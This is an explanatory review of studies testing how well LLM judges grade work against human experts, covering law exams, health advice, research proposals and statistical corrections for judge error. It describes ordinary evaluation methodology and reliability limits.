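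The judges ranked the plots much as the human markers did. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest error on a submission's total, 4.2 marks out of 70. Pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks, so Gemini was about as close to the human marks as the markers were to each other. Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger error, 6.6 marks, but the highest rank correlation, 0.91.

One likely reason is that the scale named features anyone can see, such as labels and units. A marker still has to weigh these against each other, but has less to weigh than in an essay. Unlike the human markers, the judges also saw the computer notebook that led up to each plot, which may have helped them work out what the plot should contain.

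The plots also varied far more in quality than the essays. Student plots averaged 64.3 marks out of 70, while AI-generated plots averaged 40.7. A judge that could only tell these two groups apart would still rank many of the plots correctly. This ability would not help with the essays, because the human markers gave both groups of authors the same average mark.

These results show that a broad grade on a scale can be valid when the experts agree on what they are grading and the work differs clearly in quality. They don't show how well a judge can grade quality outside its competence, because the judges could probably already recognize a good plot.

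### Law essays with official grading rules

Law examiners often have both a model answer and official grading rules, which should leave less room for disagreement than the physics essays did. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested this with essays from a mock Thai bar exam in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Five candidates answered three questions on commercial law, and three examiners and 26 LLM judges each graded all 15 answers. Every grader received the question, grading rules, model answer and candidate's answer.

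Under the rules, the examiner decides whether the candidate's conclusion matches the model answer, then how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1 out of 10, one with acceptable reasoning gets 5 or 6, and one with good reasoning gets 7 or 8. The rules don't define "acceptable" or "good".

On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with one another at 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the three judges that the researchers studied most closely, also agreed with one another at 0.75. On the remaining question, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, which is worse than chance, mainly because of three answers:

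| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three answers reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that was decisive in the model answer. The first explained the idea behind the provision, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith, but didn't give its number. Examiner A considered the omission fatal to the reasoning, while B and C considered it a smaller fault. The rules allow both readings. The three LLM judges all noticed the missing section, so the disagreement was about how much the omission mattered.

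Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these answers an average of 5 or more, closer to B's and C's marks than to A's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's marks, and only on two of the three answers. A developer who chose a judge for its agreement with the average examiner would therefore get one that follows B and C, and its high score would not show that a qualified examiner might have failed the same answers. With only three examiners, though, we can't tell whether A's reading is rare in the profession.

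The examiners could settle the dispute by agreeing on a yes-or-no criterion for this question, such as "Cites Section 1023/1", and a fixed penalty for missing it. Judges would then agree more often, but this wouldn't show which reading was right, because the examiners would just be choosing one.

The model answer and the rules each increased agreement among the judges. Alpha for the three main judges across all 15 answers was 0.77 with both, 0.57 without the rules and 0.47 without the model answer. These figures measure only agreement, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost when either was removed.

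Eight of the judges had also sat the exam, and the examiners had marked their answers without knowing that any of the candidates were language models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam result doesn't predict how it behaves as a judge. But they measured how much more a judge agreed with examiners B and C than with A. If we instead average each judge's correlations with all three examiners, the models that did better on the exam tended to be better judges. The three that scored 16 or more out of 30 had an average correlation with the examiners of 0.63, compared with 0.42 for the five that scored 12 or less. Eight models and 15 answers are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that a judge's own legal ability matters even when it has the model answer.

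Some small models simplified the grading task. Claude Haiku 4.5 could give any mark from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, but it gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect grading them pass or fail. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks whenever the conclusion was correct, even when it noted that the reasoning was incomplete.

### Rulings that only looked sound

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the three Polish rulings that an LLM judge overrated even though it had the criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, each wrote a ruling for the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each graded the three rulings. The table shows the average points.

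| Part of the grade | Maximum | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling | 20 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 28.0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5.7 | 26.3 |
| Logic | 10 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Language and style | 10 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100 | 25.0 | 87.7 |

The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions. The committee gave all three rulings zero because they cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, while GPT-4o gave each 28 points out of 30. The criterion for this category was whether a ruling used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". Applying it requires the judge to know Polish procurement law or check every citation against the analysis it was given. Although the criteria came from experts, the judge still had to do most of the legal work.

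GPT-4o also failed to distinguish the rulings by quality. The committee gave GPT-4.1's ruling 37 points and Bielik's 8, while GPT-4o gave them 88 and 85. The rulings were well written, and Karp and colleagues report that even the examiners were impressed until they read them closely.

GPT-4o did much better on narrow questions about the facts of a case. Across 101 cases, it had an average F1 score of 95.9% on yes-or-no questions such as whether the person appealing had sent a copy of the appeal to the other side. The case descriptions usually stated these facts, and GPT-4o was extracting information rather than grading work, so this isn't a fair comparison of binary and open-ended judgements. But the high score makes it unlikely that poor reading of Polish legal documents explains the inflated grades.

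The study covers only three rulings and one judge from 2024, so it can't show how often such errors occur. The Thai results suggest that newer judges can do much better when a model answer names the decisive provisions. The Thai essays were also shorter and had a clear conclusion to compare with the model answer, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the newer judges.

### What experts notice in health advice

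*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge's reasons with those of experts. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their own field and chose the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 and people without professional training judged the same pairs.

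| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The judge agreed with the experts only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, while the experts agreed with each other about three quarters of the time. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points. Such a prompt may change the judge's criteria, but it doesn't add to its knowledge.

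The judge agreed more with lay people than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, checking a judge against lay people could make it look valid in a field where experts would reject many of its verdicts.

The written explanations support this interpretation. Experts looked for harm and omissions. One psychologist objected to an answer that gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms, because patients can become fixed on such a diagnosis. The judge often overlooked such problems and instead repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a patient.

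GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The explanations are more useful because they show that knowing the medical facts isn't enough. A judge could know every symptom of a disorder and still not realise that listing them all might frighten someone who has it.

### Choosing between research proposals

A choice between two outputs has only two possible answers, but the judge still has to weigh everything it would weigh for a grade. Even experts can be unreliable at such decisions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two separate committees of specialists decided whether to accept or reject the same 166 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

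In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. To get more consistent labels than peer review usually provides, they had experienced researchers score the proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and they kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported a strong preference.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so in 77%. With 92 pairs, the model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it may have been only slightly better than guessing. The experts also felt sure about these pairs, and closer pairs would presumably be harder for everyone.

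A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. With more effort, the model might choose better, but the researchers might also change their choices.

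*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), another study of research proposals, found the same split between scores and rankings as the study of physics essays. People and LLM judges scored proposals addressing 20 research questions. GPT-4.1's scores were almost as close to the panel's average as an individual human reviewer's, but it was worse than an individual reviewer at putting the proposals in the panel's order. The other models were mostly worse still. For qualities such as soundness, a judge could give scores close to the panel's and still fail to identify the proposals that the panel thought better.

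Anyone using a judge to select proposals should therefore check its rankings as well as its average error. *TASTE* measures whether a model shares experienced researchers' preferences, but it can't show whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research, because nobody has done the proposed work yet.

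## Measuring and correcting a judge's errors in an unfamiliar field

Someone who doesn't know accounting can't tell from a judge's verdicts whether it is marking accounting answers correctly, but they can pay accountants to mark a sample of the answers and compare the two sets of marks. For binary judgements, this comparison gives two error rates, which they can use to correct the judge's pass rate on answers that no expert has marked.

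### Correcting the pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the judge passed 65 of the 70 correct answers and failed 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its sensitivity was 65/70, or 0.929, and its specificity was 15/30, or 0.5.

The outputs that a judge passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that it missed. If θ is the true share of good outputs, then

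observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. In the example, the judge passed 80% of the answers, so the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.929 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.429, or 70%.

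The formula was bound to give the right result there, because the error rates came from the same 100 answers. It is useful for new answers. If the judge passed 60% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be 23%. The observed rate would have fallen by 20 points and the corrected rate by 47, because this judge passes half of the wrong answers.

As with checklist scores, the raw pass rate isn't always too high. This judge would overstate true rates below 87.5% and understate those above.

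### The cost in expert labels

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the estimated rates. In the example, J is 0.429, so errors more than double.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 similar answers, and experts have labelled only the original 100. The method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 88% for the true pass rate. If the 100 answers were a random sample, the experts' labels alone would give 61% to 79%, so correcting this judge's verdicts would produce a less precise estimate than ignoring them.

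A method called PPI++ makes better use of a weak judge. It starts from the experts' pass rate on the sample, then adds part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the whole batch and its pass rate on the sample. For this judge, the best fraction to add is about half. If the experts passed 70% of the sample, and the judge passed 80% of the sample and 84% of the batch, the estimate would be 70 + 0.5 × 4 = 72%. The margin of error would shrink from about 9 points to 8, roughly the same improvement as 30 more expert labels would give.

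*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Correcting a more accurate judge takes fewer labels, but it can still take hundreds. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected pass rate in that example is zero, so about half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. If the same judge passed half of the answers, the corrected rate would be one third, and their formula would require nearly 900 labels for an interval that narrow. They suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad outputs, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the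 uncertainty.

### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. This is unlikely when the judge's competence varies by question. Suppose the judge in the example moves from accounting to tax, where it rejects only 20% of wrong answers instead of 50%. If half of the tax answers are correct, it will pass 86% of them all. Correcting this figure with the accounting error rates gives an estimate of 85% correct, when the true figure is 50%.

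A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, estimated in several ways.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology | 95% interval for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
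| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.046 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −0.089 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.037 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++ | −0.009 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Gemma was slightly better than Qwen at biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened the gap. The judge's J was 0.382 for Qwen's biology answers and only 0.094 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were almost worthless. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead threefold.

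Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, reporting it with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Measuring J separately requires expert labels for every model in the comparison, which adds back much of the labelling work that reusing one set of error rates would avoid.

One reason for such differences is that a judge shares more mistakes with some models than with others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used each model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. LLM judges in practice don't always compare answers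 with their own, so the pattern may be weaker for them.

### Why one successful test isn't enough

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is risky to try to avoid these costs by choosing a judge that has already done well in a published test. The paper introduces JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgements, and tests 11 models on it. The table gives two models' kappa with the human judgements on some of the datasets that use categories rather than scores.

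| What the model judged | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary examples | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions, adversarial examples | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Medical safety | 0.01 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o was an excellent judge of ordinary instruction-following but did no better than chance on medical safety, so testing it only on the first task would have given a misleading picture of how it would do on the second. Refusals may explain some of this gap. On medical questions, many models gave explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers replaced unusable responses with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero. But refusals can't explain why GPT-4o was better than Mixtral at judging instruction-following and worse at judging grammar.

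On the datasets with graded scores, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts. The two groups annotated different datasets, so the tasks may account for some of the gap, but this gap is another reason not to validate a specialist judge against lay annotators.

JUDGE-BENCH tested models from 2024 and earlier, but a judge's results on one task are still a poor guide to its results on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark. Results can also vary by subject within one test. In Tiwari's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.592 for factual questions and 0.026 for mathematics.

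### Repeated runs

Running a judge several times is much cheaper than hiring experts, and unstable verdicts suggest that something is wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how informative this signal is. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, along with variants that reworded the question, reordered the options or translated the text. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge without an answer key often has to work out the answer too.

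A model's original answer was wrong 34% of the time when its answers varied and 6% of the time when they were consistent. Sending only the inconsistent cases to an expert would therefore focus the expert's time on the answers most likely to be wrong, but it would miss the 60% of wrong answers that were consistent. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so more repetition can't expose the error.

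Consistency may be even less informative on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 audit of agreement as a confidence signal, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each. Its answers were highly consistent on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 58%.

### Panels of judges

A majority vote among different models should remove errors that only one of them makes. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label.

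On the first dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items in the first dataset, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes, by the same formula as for checklist items. Changing the prompt or temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

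These sentence pairs were often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. The panel also did better than its average member, which was right about 68% of the time. A user without expert labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

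Tests of knowledge suggest that shared errors are widespread. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Many items were variants of the same question, so the models had fewer than 282 separate gaps in knowledge, but a vote between them would have missed all 282 errors.

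A written rubric doesn't necessarily stop judges from making the same errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised decision models and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, Jev, even when they reasoned at length. The study couldn't determine whether the cause was shared training, unstated conventions in the rubrics or disagreement among the human raters.

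### Choosing a second judge

Picking a second judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging the same true or false claims. If the two judges accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept a share of

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

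If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both accept 8.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while halving each judge's error rate reduces it to 3.7%. Choosing a more accurate second judge therefore usually helps more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first judge's.

In the experiments, pairing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. Using a judge from another family may still reduce favouritism towards a model's own answers.

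Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no expert. The user asks each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In the worst cases, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the check showed that at least 11% were. The check misses consistent errors. For example, a judge that wrongly treats the lease exemption as excluding telephones will accept that claim, reject its opposite and pass.

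Panels of LLM judges can work well when experts have checked them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had three models from different companies score diagnoses, then compared their average with 300 scores from expert panels. Agreement was generally good, but the models were consistently stricter than the experts. Because the models agreed closely with one another, only the experts' scores could reveal this shared error. The researchers then used those scores to adjust the models' ratings.

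### Confidence and abstention

Another option that takes little effort is to ask the judge how confident it is and have a person check the doubtful cases. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence is significantly higher than their accuracy. If the gap were always the same, a user could correct for it. For example, if 70% of the answers that a judge rates as 90% likely to be correct are correct, the user could read 90% as 70%.

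A correction that works in one field may fail in another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 judges, most of them small, across eight kinds of task. Corrections fitted on a different task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for corrections fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. The two corrections used different formulas, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference. Corrections of this kind leave the order of the answers unchanged, so they can't make a judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

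A judge could also be allowed to answer "not sure", but on its own this leaves the judge to decide how much doubt is too much. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead used labelled answers to set the threshold. The judges marked answers to factual questions as true or false without an answer key, and the researchers calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to each verdict. As the threshold, they chose the highest level of uncertainty at which they could still be 95% confident that the error rate was below a target.

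This standard is strict. If the target error rate is 10% and a threshold accepts 100 labelled verdicts, the threshold passes with four wrong verdicts but fails with five, because the true error rate could then plausibly be above 10%.

The method kept the error rate below the target in every test, but often by discarding most of the verdicts. The table shows the share of verdicts that remained when Qwen3 8B judged its own answers with a target error rate of 20%.

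| Questions | Judge's own knowledge | With web search when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% |

On three of the four question sets, the judge could give an acceptable verdict from its own knowledge on fewer than one answer in ten. With web search, it could do so for most of the rest, which again suggests that missing information was the main problem. But with a target of 10%, the judge with web search kept only 2% of its verdicts on Natural Questions and 4% on HotpotQA. Larger models may abstain less.

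Badshah and colleagues used about 1,000 labelled answers to set each threshold, and the guarantee covers only questions of the same kind. Users therefore still need labels, but the judge's abstentions show them which answers to leave to an expert.

### Planting known errors

A user who has outputs known to be correct can make faulty ones by inserting errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. She made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six judges assessed the correct and faulty versions separately. Youden's J is the share of faulty versions a judge flagged minus the share of correct versions it flagged.

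When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records, and J was about zero. Showing them everything the agent did and the hospital system's responses reduced that share to 6% and raised J to 0.75. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, did worse than the general model of the same size, so specialising in the field doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge.

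Planting errors takes less work than labelling every output, but someone still has to know which outputs are correct and which changes would matter. Here, most of those decisions came from a benchmark's grading rules and a stricter automatic checker. Models' natural errors may also be subtler than a tenfold overdose, in which case this test would overstate the judge's J.

Even a fairly accurate judge can give mostly false warnings when errors are rare. With a J of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 6%, a judge catches about 81% of faulty records. If 100 of 10,000 records were faulty, it would flag about 81 of them along with 594 correct records, so about one warning in eight would be real.
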